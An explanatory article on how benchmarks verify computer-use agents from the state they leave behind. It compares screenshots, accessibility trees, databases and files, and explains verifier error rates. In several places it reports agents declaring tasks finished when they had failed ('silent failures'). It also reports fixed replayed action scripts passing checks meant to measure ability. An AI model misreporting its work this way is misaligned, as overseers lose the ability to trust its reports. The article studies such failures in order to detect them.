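# Why scoring computer-use agents by outcome takes more than one state signal

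## How can a computer-use agent be scored by the state it leaves behind?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software to carry out tasks, mainly through the graphical user interface (GUI), the windows, buttons and forms a person would use. The agent receives a task in ordinary language and a screenshot. It sends a click or keystrokes, receives a new screenshot, and repeats this until it declares the task finished or runs out of steps. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for a September 2026 model, lists filling in online forms, updating customer records and tidying calendars among the tasks such an agent can take over.

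In Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), the top models scored 98% on 52 short tasks in the browser versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, working from screenshots alone. They lost most of the missing points by misreading values on the screen, and they usually still reported the work as done. An agent's own account of a run is therefore weak evidence of success. Designers of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method, mostly rely instead on the final state, meaning everything true of the machine, its applications and their servers when the agent stops. In a flight-booking example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, the agent may say it succeeded, but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation.

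### Why the result counts and not the clicks

An agent's trajectory is the recorded sequence of its observations and actions in one run. Several early datasets scored agents by comparing this record, action by action, with a reference solution. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) objected in *WebArena* that this comparison ignores whether the actions achieved anything and does not allow for other valid solutions. In *OSWorld*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) similarly criticised datasets of recorded demonstrations for assuming one solution per task and penalising correct alternatives.

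Computer tasks can often be done in more than one way. One OSWorld task is to fill every blank cell in a block of a spreadsheet with the value above it. A person would use the spreadsheet program, but an agent can write a short Python script that edits the file, and both methods can produce the same cells. The research group Epoch AI inspected every task in the benchmark and found that about 15% need only a terminal, and that scripts can replace much of the intended GUI work in another 30%. OSWorld's scoring does not distinguish between these methods. In its own practice, Anthropic found that checking for a fixed order of steps was too brittle, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers did not anticipate.

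Dong (2026) argues in *OSWorld-Pro* that a single verdict after hundreds of steps doesn't show how or why an agent failed, though an agent that mistypes needs a different fix from one that misses buttons. Dong split more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and had language models judge each one. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on OSWorld-Pro, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. The trajectory is therefore worth keeping for diagnosis, and worth checking when the task itself restricts the route, such as when a user forbids the agent to email anyone. Otherwise, an agent that reaches the right result by an unusual path should not lose points for it.

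### One task, five end states

Take an agent whose task is to file a $240 expense claim through a web form. When it stops, the world could be in any of these conditions:

1. Stored once: the server holds one new claim, for $240.
2. Confirmation shown but nothing stored: the browser displays a thank-you page, but the server failed to write the claim.
3. Form filled but not submitted: the right details stand in the right boxes, and the agent never pressed the submit button.
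4. Stored twice: the agent pressed the button, saw no response and pressed it again, so the server holds two claims for $240.
5. Sent to an outside portal: the form passed the claim on to another company's system, and nobody scoring the run can read that system's database.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by the University of Hong Kong's XLANG Lab and collaborators, includes longer tasks of this kind. Its opening example is a reimbursement claim in which the agent must also extract the amount from messy receipts, trace the order through email and bank records, and react to a message that arrives halfway through.

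A run succeeds if the claim is stored once. It fails if the form was never submitted, the confirmation was false, or the claim was duplicated. If the claim went to the outside portal, success depends on what the portal did with it, which the verifier (the program, model or person that decides whether a run succeeded) cannot check.

Scoring an agent by the state it leaves behind depends largely on the commit, the moment when the server stores the change. Typing the amount comes before the commit, and pressing the button only requests it. A thank-you page normally follows a commit, but a badly built site can display one without it. The contents of an unsubmitted form are volatile state, which exists only while the application is open. Once the server stores the claim, it is persistent state and remains after the browser closes.

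The second of the two duplicate claims is an unrequested change, meaning a change to stored data that the task did not ask for. Detecting one requires knowing the state before the run as well as after it. If the employee had already filed a $240 claim the week before, two matching records would be correct. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a system for checking agents' runs, therefore allows a record of the state before the run as evidence.

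### What the verifier can read

Every verifier has only a partial view of the final state. It relies on state signals, each of which shows part of that state. A screenshot is a picture of the screen at one moment. The accessibility tree is the structured list of interface elements, with their roles, names and values, that software exposes to assistive tools such as screen readers. Application logs record events as programs run, and a network trace records the requests a browser sent and the responses it received. Files hold documents and settings. A backend database is where an application's server keeps its lasting records.

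For the expense claim, a screenshot might show the thank-you page, and a network trace might show the request that carried the $240. A database query would return the stored row, if there is one. Sun and colleagues similarly distinguish an attempt from its effect: an action log records that the agent tried to make an edit, and reading the file can show whether the edit lasted.

*StateAct* (2026), a paper on agents that act on program state directly, treats the screen as a rendering of that state and points out that many distinct states render to the same picture. A spreadsheet total, for example, looks identical whether the cell holds a formula or a typed number. The consequence for scoring takes only a little notation. Let s be the final state, and let G(s) be the truth about whether the run succeeded. Signal number i supplies a reading gᵢ(s), and the verifier's verdict is some function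 of the readings alone:

verdict = V(g₁(s), g₂(s), …, gₖ(s))

Suppose two final states, one a success and the other a failure, give the same reading on every signal. The verifier V has the same inputs for both, so it returns the same verdict, and a verdict of pass or fail is wrong for one of them. A cleverer rule or a stronger model as judge does not help. Telling the two states apart requires another signal on which they differ. Without one, V can abstain, which means giving neither verdict because the evidence does not settle which is right.

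The screen can look identical whether a claim was stored once or falsely confirmed, but a query to the company's database distinguishes the two. That query doesn't help with a claim sent to the outside portal, because the record is in a database the verifier cannot open. If the portal's pages show the claim as received, filing it is a screen-only action, meaning that the verifier can confirm its effect from the interface but not from any log, file or database it can read. Whether an action is screen-only depends on the verifier's access as well as the action, since the portal's operator could look the claim up. *StateAct* calls direct queries "effectively invertible" over the part of the state a task touches, meaning that the query results determine that part. This is plausible where the verifier can make such queries, which it cannot do for the portal.

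The final state is also not always enough. *Work Agents*, a survey by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), expresses verification as a function of the task, the starting state, the trajectory, the current state and the outcome so far. The extra inputs help a verifier detect duplicates and check restrictions on how the agent does the task. For many tasks, though, a verifier can rely mostly on one well-chosen reading of the state. The survey cites AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, where a messaging task counts as complete only when the phone's SMS database contains the intended message.

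### How WebArena and OSWorld read the state

WebArena (July 2023) uses copies of a shop, a forum, a software-development site and a content-management system. Its designers ran these copies themselves, so they had access to the data behind the pages. WebArena scores its 812 tasks in three ways.

When the task was a question, a script compared the agent's answer with a reference answer by checking for an exact match, checking for required words, or asking a language model whether the two meant the same thing. When the agent had to find a page, the script compared the page's address with the expected one. When the agent had to change something, a small program called a locator fetched the relevant content through a database query, a call to the website's programming interface, or a page element, and a second step checked that content for the required words. For example, one task was to post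 a question about needing a car in New York. The script found the address of the latest post, checked that it was in the "nyc" forum, then opened the post and looked for the required phrase in its text.

The locator determines which signal the score is based on. Anthropic describes WebArena's backend checks as confirming that an order exists, not merely that a confirmation page appeared. A locator that reads page elements offers less protection because it depends on what the site displays. *WebChoreArena* (2025), a later benchmark that adopted WebArena's scoring, describes checking changes by extracting designated elements from the page after the agent acts.

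OSWorld, from April 2024, applied the idea to a whole desktop. Its 369 tasks run on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that testers can reset to a saved state. Each task has a getter function, which extracts data from the final state, and an evaluator function, which uses that data to check whether the agent succeeded. Xie and colleagues wrote 134 different evaluator functions because applications store their state in different places. For spreadsheets, the scripts mostly open the resulting file and compare it with a reference copy or inspect particular settings. For a task that involves deleting Amazon's cookies, they read the browser's cookie data. When the agent has to draft an email, they read the text from the compose window's accessibility tree, because there is no sent message to check yet.

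In some tasks, the testers' software saves a file or reopens an application after the agent's last action, before reading the state. This makes the state easier to retrieve, but it can also save changes that the agent didn't, so an unsaved edit may pass. That is fair only if the task didn't require saving. Both benchmarks also include impossible tasks, which the agent passes by declaring that they can't be done, so the score depends on its answer rather than any change to the machine.

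These designs and their first results have since been superseded. The best agent initially scored 14.41% on WebArena, where people scored 78.24%, and 12.24% on OSWorld, where people scored 72.36%. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) uses a successor, WebArena-Verified, with audited tasks and deterministic evaluators. XLANG Lab worked through more than 300 pieces of feedback before releasing OSWorld-Verified in July 2025. *OSWorld 2.0* followed in June 2026 with 108 much longer tasks that average 27.25 checkpoints each. Its scripts still read the final state, and they give credit for checkpoints met in any order.

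### From wrong verdicts to a wrong score

A verifier can pass a failed run (a false positive) or fail a successful one (a false negative). Epoch AI found both errors among OSWorld's scripts. In one task, the agent must zoom out a little on a spreadsheet with enormous cells, and the script accepts any lower zoom level, even an unreadable 10%. In another, the agent must search for rental cars from the 10th to the 11th of the next month, and the script fails an otherwise correct search unless the time for both days is noon, which the instruction never mentions. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 recorded failures and found that such cases are frequent enough to matter.

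The two errors push the score in opposite directions:

measured rate = true rate × share of successes accepted + (1 − true rate) × share of failures accepted

Suppose an agent makes 200 attempts at filing expense claims and succeeds in 120, a true success rate of 60%. The verifier accepts 90% of the successes, which is a false negative rate of 10%, and 15% of the failures, which is a false positive rate of 15%. It passes 108 successes and 12 failures, 120 runs in all, so the measured rate is 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.15 = 0.60. This matches the true rate, although 24 of the 200 verdicts are wrong. A benchmark can thus report an accurate average while mislabeling individual runs, which is a serious defect if developers use those labels to train the next agent.

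The errors no longer cancel when the agent improves. With the same verifier and a true rate of 90%, the measured rate is 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.825. A true gain of 30 points is measured as 22.5, because the formula multiplies every true difference by the difference between the two acceptance shares, here 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75. An agent that never failed would score 90%. That ceiling matters more now than it did in 2024. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results, listed the leading agent at 90.2% in August. At that level, a few wrongly rejected successes can make up much of the remaining distance to 100%.

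The formula requires a rule for counting abstentions. Sun and colleagues count them as failures when computing accuracy over all runs, which can lower both acceptance shares. They report accuracy on the decided runs separately.

The two shares also depend on which successes and failures an agent produces, so they are not fixed properties of a verifier. For example, say a verifier passes all runs that end on the thank-you page and no others, and two agents each truly succeed 60% of the time, always reaching that page when they do. If one agent's failures all end on the same page with a false confirmation, it scores 100%, while an agent whose failures all stop at a filled but unsubmitted form scores 60%.

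## What do the screen and the accessibility tree reveal, and what do they hide?

A screenshot can show whether a task was completed when the requested result is visible. Sumyk and Kosovan (2025), in *Are We Done Yet?*, gave vision-language models a task description and the final screenshot from a Mac, and asked whether the agent had finished. One task was to switch the computer to dark mode, which changes most of the display. Screenshots work equally well for checking the position of a title on a slide, the value in a visible spreadsheet cell, or an error message above a form. For layout and appearance, a screenshot is often better evidence than the underlying file.

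A confirmation message is weaker evidence because it reports a change that happened elsewhere. It may also disappear before the verifier checks the screen. Phone apps often confirm an action with a toast, a small notice that fades after a few seconds, and a screenshot taken after that will miss it.

Much of the final state never appears on the screen. A tab the agent never opened can contain a required field that is still blank. A closed mail folder may or may not contain the draft. A settings file can keep its old value after the agent has changed the option in a dialog box. Unsaved edits are especially easy to miss because the screen can look the same before and after saving. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, describe an agent that had to create a note with a given name and text in the phone app Markor. The editor displayed both, and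 automated judges passed the run, but the agent had never saved the note and the file did not exist.

### The argument against a single screenshot

Abrich (2026), in *Screenshots Are Not State*, gives a formal argument that one screenshot is not enough for such tasks. It has four steps:

1. Success depends on a fact that is off-screen, such as the contents of an unopened tab.
2. For someone who already knows everything visible on the screen, a picture of that screen adds nothing about the hidden fact. In statistical terms, the screenshot and the outcome are independent given the visible state.
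3. A verifier that receives only the picture must base its verdict on the picture. Further processing cannot add information that the picture lacks, a result known as the data processing inequality.
4. Among runs that end with the same visible state, the verifier therefore passes failures at the same rate as successes.

For runs with the same visible state, this gives:

share wrongly passed = share passed × share that failed

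If some of those runs failed, the right-hand side is zero only when the verifier passes none of them. So a single-screenshot verifier that never passes a failed run must also reject every successful run that ends on the same screen as a failed one.

The argument is valid, but it depends mostly on the second step. Abrich's proof starts from that independence and derives the rest in a few lines. The independence also holds when the deciding fact is on the screen, since a picture adds nothing to a complete description of what it depicts. In practice, what matters is the share of runs ending on a given screen that have failed. An off-screen fact can keep that share above zero, but the argument does not establish how large it is.

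The value of a confirmation page as evidence depends on how often the software shows it after a failed run. In the earlier example, 120 of the 200 expense claims succeeded. Suppose every successful run ends on the thank-you page, and so do 4 of the 80 failures. A verifier that passes every run ending on that page makes four mistakes, but 120 of the 124 runs it passes are successes, so the page raises the probability of success from 60% to 97%. If 60 of the failures ended there instead, the probability would be only 67%.

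Abrich goes further in the introduction and claims that a screenshot carries no information about off-screen state. The thank-you page is a counterexample, because what appears on screen usually shares a cause with what happens off screen. Still, one screenshot cannot rule out a failure that would look the same.

### Opening the right view

The formal result allows a remedy that Abrich calls an inspection channel, which is any further source of information about the outcome. Examples include querying a database, opening the relevant tab, or looking up the saved record in the application. For many tasks, then, the argument supports looking at another screen rather than getting database access.

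A correction in the paper's second version illustrates this. In the original experiment, an agent had to enter two records, and the experimenter crashed it after it saved the first. Without Abrich's tool, which logs completed saves, the restarted agent entered a duplicate in 10 of 16 episodes with one model and 11 of 16 with another. Abrich had credited the tool with reducing the duplicates to zero. But the agents without it had received only a list of form controls and links, with none of the page's text, so they often had no way to find the record they had already saved.

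In the rerun, every agent received the visible text of the page and could keep notes, though the crash erased them. The agents created no duplicates in 32 episodes, without any access to the database. In 20 episodes, the saved record was in the page text on the first screen after the restart. In the other 12, it appeared after the agent opened a list or search page. Six inputs changed between the two experiments, so the page text may not fully explain the result. Abrich nevertheless retracted the original claim.

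Abrich lists three cases where opening another view does not help: a change that the server stores only after the agent has looked, a second worker acting on the same job, and a record that no list or search page displays. Reopening a page can also do harm. Reloading some web forms submits them again, so a verifier checking for a duplicate of the expense claim could create one.

### Tests on desktop recordings

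Abrich tested the argument on recordings from OSWorld-Verified, the corrected edition of the desktop benchmark. The first test used 120 runs by agents based on Claude Opus 4.5 in ten Ubuntu applications. The agents succeeded in 63 runs. The other 57 were silent failures, in which the agent failed but reported success. A judge model received one screenshot from each run and scored how suspicious it looked.

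The measure was AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen success. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that guesses scores 0.5. This one scored 0.523. Before any adjustment of its threshold, it rejected a slightly larger share of the successes (24 of 63) than of the failures (20 of 57).

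The judge may explain part of that weakness. It had 4 billion parameters, which is small for a model that interprets images, and Abrich had trained it on 1,800 synthetic web forms rather than desktop programs. Abrich is also the founder and chief executive of the company that develops the tool under test and sells services built on it. Abrich discloses this in the paper, but an independent repetition would be stronger evidence.

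For the second test, Abrich trained a new version of the judge on 440 examples from six Ubuntu applications, using the first and last frames of each run. He tested it on 160 runs in four applications that were not in its training data. The AUROC rose from 0.627 to 0.791. Because the training changed along with the number of frames, the extra frame may account for only part of the gain.

The gain was largest in the image editor GIMP, where the AUROC rose from 0.504 to 0.909, probably because many image-editing tasks involve changing an image, and one picture of the result doesn't show the original. In the spreadsheet program LibreOffice Calc, where the relevant cells are often in view, the AUROC rose less, from 0.796 to 0.863.

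According to Abrich, about 45% of the silent failures in the second test were non-visual, meaning they involved files, mail folders or settings that pixels alone could not reveal. This figure needs some caution because the paper does not list the failures with their causes. At one threshold the judge missed 35 of the 73 failures, or 48%, so the 45% may largely reflect what this judge overlooked. A better model may see failures that a small one misses. The paper's limitations section also gives 45% as the share of non-visual errors that the judge misses, which is a different measure.

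Larger models judge a single screenshot more accurately. In Sumyk and Kosovan's 2025 study, which used models that are now old, the best agreement with human labels was 73%. Wang and colleagues tested four newer models on 931 phone runs, 53% of them successful. From the final screenshot alone, the models matched the human labels on 80.5% to 85.5% of runs. The near-chance result in the first desktop test therefore probably reflects the judge model's small size as well as the limits of screenshots.

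Verifiers' scores can be lower when the labels come from the machine's state. Sun and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash the instruction and the final screenshot. Its verdicts matched the benchmarks' own state checks on 78.4% of AndroidWorld runs, 73.4% of OSWorld runs and 71.6% of runs on ScienceBoard, a benchmark of scientific software. Only 23.7% of the ScienceBoard runs had succeeded, so a verifier that rejected every run would have scored 76.3%.

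### What judges of phone recordings miss

Wang and colleagues also studied why judges go wrong. They ran each of five judging methods from existing benchmarks with two models, GPT-5-mini and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, and examined the runs on which at least four of the five methods gave the wrong verdict. Most of these errors with GPT-5-mini were false negatives (30 of 48), while most with Qwen were false positives (71 of 78).

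| Error | Example | GPT-5-mini | Qwen |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| **False negatives** | | | |
| Last-frame anchoring | The agent created a folder, then moved to another screen | 12 | 1 |
| Unfamiliar success state | The task was to start a chat, but the judges required a sent message | 9 | 4 |
| Invisible state change | The agent queued songs but never opened the queue | 7 | 1 |
| Verification gap | No frame confirms that the account became private | 2 | 1 |
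| **False positives** | | | |
| Surface match | The flight results looked right, but the agent never identified the cheapest | 8 | 17 |
| Partial completion | The agent typed a note but did not save it | 5 | 27 |
| Constraint violation | The agent opened a parking lot without checking that it was the nearest | 5 | 27 |

The queue task is the clearest case of an invisible state change. The agent had to add several named songs to a music player's queue. It chose "Add to queue" from a menu for each song but never opened the queue, which would have displayed the songs, so no screenshot showed the result. The judges failed the run, but the human annotators, who could also read the agent's actions, passed it.

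Invisible changes account for a small share of the errors in the table. In many of the others, the evidence was in the recording, such as an earlier frame that showed the new folder. A better model or more frames might fix these mistakes of reading or attention. But the table probably undercounts hidden failures. If an edit looked saved in every frame but was not, annotators working from the recording would usually label the run a success, and a judge that agreed with them would count as correct.

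Wang and colleagues gave the same judges up to 48 frames from each run, and accuracy rose by 2.4 to 7.0 percentage points. The extra frames can show a toast notification that has since vanished or a result that the agent later navigated away from. They can also expose a wrong answer. In one of Sun and colleagues' recordings, an agent had to choose a nearby park and gave a convincing final answer. A map from 18 steps earlier showed a closer park, but two of three automated judges passed the run.

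A longer recording is little use if the image quality is too low for the judge to read the amounts and labels in it. Wang and colleagues held the total number of pixels constant and found that accuracy was about 4 points lower with 192 very small frames than with 12 sharper ones.

### What the accessibility tree adds and loses

The accessibility tree supplies some facts as text, so the verifier can get them without reading pixels. Its entries can also include each element's state and the operations it supports, according to *Hybrid Computer Use* (2026), a paper on agents that can use both the tree and the screen. For the expense form, the tree might list a text field called "Amount" with the value 240.00, a ticked checkbox and a disabled button. A verifier can compare the amount exactly, whereas a vision model might misread 240 as 248. On the web, the tree can also identify the page through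 its title, headings and link addresses.

The accessibility tree leaves out most of the page's appearance. It may contain every word on a slide without showing that two text boxes overlap or that the title is barely legible against its background. Programs that draw their own content, such as maps and image editors, may add no elements to the tree for what they draw. Many programs also create the rows of a long list only as the user scrolls to them, so if a message is missing from the tree, the agent may have deleted it or the program may not have created its row yet.

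The quality of the tree also depends on the software's developers. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (2026), a study of the interface data used to train computer-use agents, reports that in the newer collection it examined, about 43% of elements that needed a description had none. Among input controls the share was 73%, or 69% if hint text counts as a name. These are upper bounds, because the data do not distinguish decorative images from meaningful ones. Even so, the tree may show a verifier that a checkbox is ticked but not what the checkbox is for.

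*Tactile* (2026), which describes a system that operates software mainly through accessibility data, warns that the tree can also contain incorrect or stale entries, and that some applications have thousands of elements, many of them redundant or off-screen. Off-screen elements can be useful, for example when they include text from further down a page than the screenshot shows, but they can also mislead a verifier that searches for a word and finds it in something the user cannot see.

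Verifiers often shorten the tree before a model reads it. Sun and colleagues kept one line for each element, dropped elements with neither a name nor any properties, cut names to 110 characters and returned at most 150 lines at a time. A model may therefore see only the first page of a long document unless it searches for more.

The accessibility tree shares the screenshot's main limitation because it describes only the currently open interface. If the thank-you page shows a false message, the tree will contain that message as text.

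### Screenshots and trees compared

Sun and colleagues compared the two signals on recordings from WebArena, using the benchmark's own checks as the reference. Their verifier, VeriCUA, examined each recording for evidence on every requirement of the task. A case counted as decided when that evidence settled it. For undecided cases, VeriCUA used a quick judgement that a model had made before the detailed examination.

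| Evidence | Accuracy | Cases decided |
|---|---:|---:|
| Screenshots | 80.0% | 33% |
| Screenshots and trees | 80.0% | 75% |
| Trees alone | 76.7% | 85% |

Adding accessibility trees to screenshots more than doubled the share of cases the verifier decided from explicit evidence, but accuracy stayed at 80.0%. The verifier's fallback, a quick judgement on undecided cases, helps explain this. With screenshots alone, two-thirds of the verdicts came from the fallback, so the accuracy in that setup mostly measures how good the quick judgement was. With trees added, only a quarter of the verdicts came from it.

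That evidence is still useful because a person can inspect it and a verifier can abstain when it has none. However, reaching a decision doesn't mean the decision is accurate. With trees alone, VeriCUA decided the most cases and made the most mistakes, as the bottom row of the table shows. One possible reason is that the text seemed to settle requirements that also depended on something visual.

The differences in accuracy are small enough to treat with care. On the full set of 715 WebArena recordings, VeriCUA scored 82.7% with both signals, almost 3 points away from its other reported result with the same inputs. The accuracy of three simpler judges that Sun and colleagues ran on the full set changed by less than 2 points when they received trees alone instead of both signals. On phones, Wang and colleagues found that adding trees to three screenshots changed accuracy by less than half a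 point. WebArena's shops and forums are mostly text, which should favour the tree. An image editor or a presentation program would probably be a harder test for it.

Two of Sun and colleagues' recordings show how each signal can supply what the other lacks. In the first, a long desktop task ended with an exported file, and every competing judge passed the run. VeriCUA examined a frame showing a preview and found the text at the top instead of in the centre. A list of the words would not have exposed the mistake, because the words were there.

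The second recording came from an online shop. The final screen showed cheap shoes and looked like a success. The tree showed that the page was the results of a keyword search, not the category page that the task required, and that it listed prices above the limit. Only the tree revealed these facts in this recording, though a larger screenshot that included the page's address and the rest of the list might have done so too.

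### When people judge the same recordings

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) makes a serious case for trusting screenshots. It describes the Universal Verifier, a system that relies on the recording of a run. The system first turns the task into a list of separate criteria, without using any information about what the agent did. It then rates every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion and examines the most relevant ones closely. In a further pass, it checks for side effects that nobody requested, such as an extra item in a shopping cart.

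The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two judges would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On 106 web runs, the Universal Verifier's kappa with the human labels was 0.58, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Pairs of human annotators had a kappa of 0.53 to 0.57, so by this measure the verifier agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

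The Universal Verifier was also much less lenient than earlier screenshot judges. It passed 8% of the runs that people had labelled failures, compared with 60% for WebVoyager's judge and 40% for WebJudge. Giving those two judges a newer model narrowed the gap but did not close it, so Rosset and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to the way their system selects and examines screenshots. Its strictness also led it to reject 31% of the runs that people had labelled successes.

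The verifier's agreement with the annotators rose from a kappa of 0.39 to 0.63 after they read its verdicts and explanations. The annotators changed about 17% of their outcome verdicts, and 31 of the 34 changes were from success to failure. Some of these were plainly corrections. One annotator had passed a search for the cheapest Porsche that met certain conditions, then noticed a cheaper one in the results. A systematic verifier can catch details that people overlook in long recordings. But annotators may also defer to a confident explanation, so the higher kappa is not independent confirmation.

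In all of these comparisons, people judged the same recordings as the verifier, so both could miss the same failures. If a site displayed a thank-you page without storing the claim, both could pass the run, and the study would count that as agreement. The 8% is therefore the share of runs that people would fail and the verifier passes. The share of actual failures that it passes could be higher. Rosset and colleagues tell their system to treat screenshots as ground truth when they conflict with the agent's claims. This is a sensible safeguard against an agent that invents results, but it doesn't help when the page itself displays a false result.

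How much this matters depends on the task. If a user asks for the cheapest car in a list, the relevant facts are on the screen, and careful people can usually judge the result correctly from the recording. In one of Rosset and colleagues' shopping examples, the agent only had to take the purchase to the last step before committing, so there was no stored order to verify. Their study is good evidence for tasks like these, but weaker evidence for tasks that end with a saved form or a sent message.

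AndroidWorld allows a rough comparison because its programs inspect the phone's stored state. In Wang and colleagues' sample, those programs rejected about 13% of the runs that people had labelled successes. Some of the rejections may be errors in the programs, and others may be failures that the recordings did not show. To tell them apart, someone would have to examine the stored data for each disputed run.

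## What do databases and files reveal, and what do checks on them miss?

A check on stored data reads the records an application keeps, so a misleading message on the screen does not affect it. For the expense claim, the verifier would query the company's database and count the claims. Stored data is usually the best evidence for tasks that create, change or delete records. But if the verifier's queries don't cover a mistake, it will pass the run even when the database holds clear evidence of that mistake.

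### A stored-state check, step by step

1. The tester resets the machine and its servers to a known state, so that records from an earlier run cannot count as the agent's work.
2. The tester saves a snapshot, which is a copy of the relevant tables and files.
3. The agent attempts the task through the GUI.
4. When the agent stops, the verifier queries the same tables and files.
5. The verifier compares the result with the snapshot and with what the task requested.

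For the expense claim, suppose the snapshot is a table called `claims_before` and the agent works for employee 417. The query could be:

```sql
SELECT id, amount, status
FROM claims
WHERE employee_id = 417
  AND id NOT IN (SELECT id FROM claims_before);
```

The run passes if the query returns exactly one row, with the amount 240.00 and the status "submitted". A claim stored once meets this condition, a duplicate produces two rows, and a false confirmation or an unsubmitted form produces none. A claim sent to the outside portal also produces no rows, whether or not the portal accepted it, so the verifier should abstain or use other evidence for that task.

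Small differences in the query can change the verdict. A query that asked only whether employee 417 has a $240 claim would pass the duplicate. If the employee had filed a claim for the same amount the week before, the query would also pass an agent that did nothing. A query can also miss an error in a data type. *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks, describes a run in which everything the user could see was correct and the only error was the type of a stored field. If an amount were stored as text instead of a number, a query that converts both values to text before comparing them would miss the error.

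In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) describe DigiWorld, a benchmark of 15 Android apps that follows the same cycle. Before testing any agent, they run each task's check on the starting data and drop every combination of task and data that already passes. Otherwise, an agent could get credit for a payment that was already in the account history.

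Resetting to exactly the same state every time lets a fixed sequence of actions complete many tasks. D'Oro and colleagues recorded the actions from a model's successful runs and replayed them with a script that did not read the screen. The script completed 71.1% of OSWorld's tasks, compared with 70.6% for the model. On DigiWorld, which varies the data, the visual theme and the starting screen, the script completed 6.9% and the model 45.7%. The checks correctly passed the script's successful runs, because those runs produced the required results. But a correct final state is weak evidence of an agent's ability if the same clicks always produce it.

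### Databases and phone storage in MobileWorld

Most commercial apps keep their records on servers that a benchmark's designers cannot query. Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in their phone benchmark, *MobileWorld*, by replacing such apps with open-source ones and running the servers themselves. They used Mattermost instead of Slack and Mastodon instead of X. The benchmark has 201 tasks in 20 apps, and most of its checks read one of two kinds of stored data.

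The first kind is in the servers' databases. For Mattermost, the designers created a set of users and conversations, then saved a copy of the folder that holds the database and uploaded files. They restore this copy before every task and start the server from it. After the agent stops, the verifier queries the database for the expected message or chat group. One Mastodon task is to reply to a post about moussaka with the words "Nice sharing, i love it". The verifier fetches the reply from the database and compares its text with those words.

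The second kind is on the phone. Alarms, calendar events and email drafts may never reach a server, but the test phone is simulated, and the verifier has full access to every app's files. One task is to set a weekend alarm for 8:25 a.m. with a particular ringtone and no vibration. The verifier uses Android's debugging tool to read these settings from the clock app's storage.

The verifier scores 95 of the 201 tasks (47.3%) using server databases and 74 (36.8%) using storage on the phone. In another 22, it compares the agent's written answer with a reference. For the remaining 10, it relies on callbacks, which are records that specially modified apps write when certain events occur.

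This access has drawbacks. A passing check shows that the agent can send a message in Mattermost, but the agent may not be able to do the same in Slack. The servers also have to run reliably. D'Oro and colleagues left 57 Mastodon and Mattermost tasks out of their MobileWorld replay experiment because the servers were unstable on their machines.

### Two phone runs that only stored records could settle

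Sun and colleagues describe two Android runs that two simpler verifiers misjudged and their own verifier, VeriCUA, judged correctly from stored data. One simpler verifier was a model that judged the final screenshot. The other was a script that a model had written for the task, with full access to the device.

In the first run, the agent had to put songs in a music player's queue in a given order. Both simpler verifiers marked the run as failed, but VeriCUA read the queue from the app's playback database and found the requested songs in the requested order. Judges of phone recordings also wrongly marked a similar task as failed.

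The second task was to record one video. The agent recorded three clips and reported success, and both simpler verifiers passed the run. VeriCUA found all three clips in the phone's media store, the database in which Android lists photos and videos. The last screen of a camera app doesn't show how many recordings the agent made. The script could have counted them, so it probably failed because of what it was written to check. VeriCUA's instructions specify that a request for one video means exactly one new video since the start of the run.

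Full access to the device did not help the script in either case. On scientific software, Sun and colleagues found that such scripts passed 21.7% of failed runs, while VeriCUA passed 5.4%. They suggest the scripts did worse because the model that wrote them had not explored the application first, so a script could look for data in the wrong place. VeriCUA lists the relevant folders and database tables before it writes its checks.

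### What stored records leave out

Some tasks concern volatile state, such as leaving a document open at a certain page. The verifier can check this while the program is running, but the disk may hold no record of it. Sun and colleagues therefore label each reading as persistent or volatile. When VeriCUA has access to the machine, it needs at least one persistent reading to confirm a requirement.

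A verifier can also miss data that an app has already committed. Many phone apps store data in SQLite, which can keep recent changes in a separate log file before merging them into the main database file. A verifier that copies only the main file may therefore read an older state and mark a successful run as failed.

File checks also miss how a document looks. A presentation file records the text, font and position of each box on a slide, but whether the text fits inside the box depends on how the program draws it. A missing font on the test machine can change that.

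When a task is a question, the right result is an answer to the user and the database may not change at all, so the verifier needs the agent's reply as well as the database. Of DigiWorld's 387 task templates, 150 ask for information such as an account balance. D'Oro and colleagues take the correct answer from the database and compare it with the agent's reply, allowing for different ways of writing numbers and dates.

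A verifier may also miss valid results by looking in too few places. If a user asks for a photo without naming a folder, any standard photo folder should be acceptable, and a script that looks only in the usual camera folder would fail some successful runs. VeriCUA's instructions therefore recommend listing a broad set of locations rather than testing for one exact path. Under its rules, one persistent record is enough to confirm that a requirement was met, but rejecting it takes two separate findings, because a file that one search missed may still exist.

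Finally, some changes reach the database after the verifier has read it, because many servers accept a request immediately and process it later. If the verifier queries two seconds after the agent stops and the server stores the expense claim after five, the verifier marks a successful run as a failure. If the agent pressed the button twice, the verifier may pass a failed run because it finds the first claim before the second arrives. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026), a study of accidental damage, records delayed damage as a separate outcome. Repeating the query until the results stop changing reduces the risk, but doesn't remove it unless the verifier can also confirm that the server has no work waiting.

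### Requested changes and everything else

Every check on stored data tests only for certain things. The earlier query about employee 417 would find a duplicate claim in that employee's name. It would miss a claim that the agent had filed for a colleague, because it excludes other employees. It would also miss an older claim that the agent had altered or deleted, because it returns only new rows, even though the evidence would be in the database in both cases.

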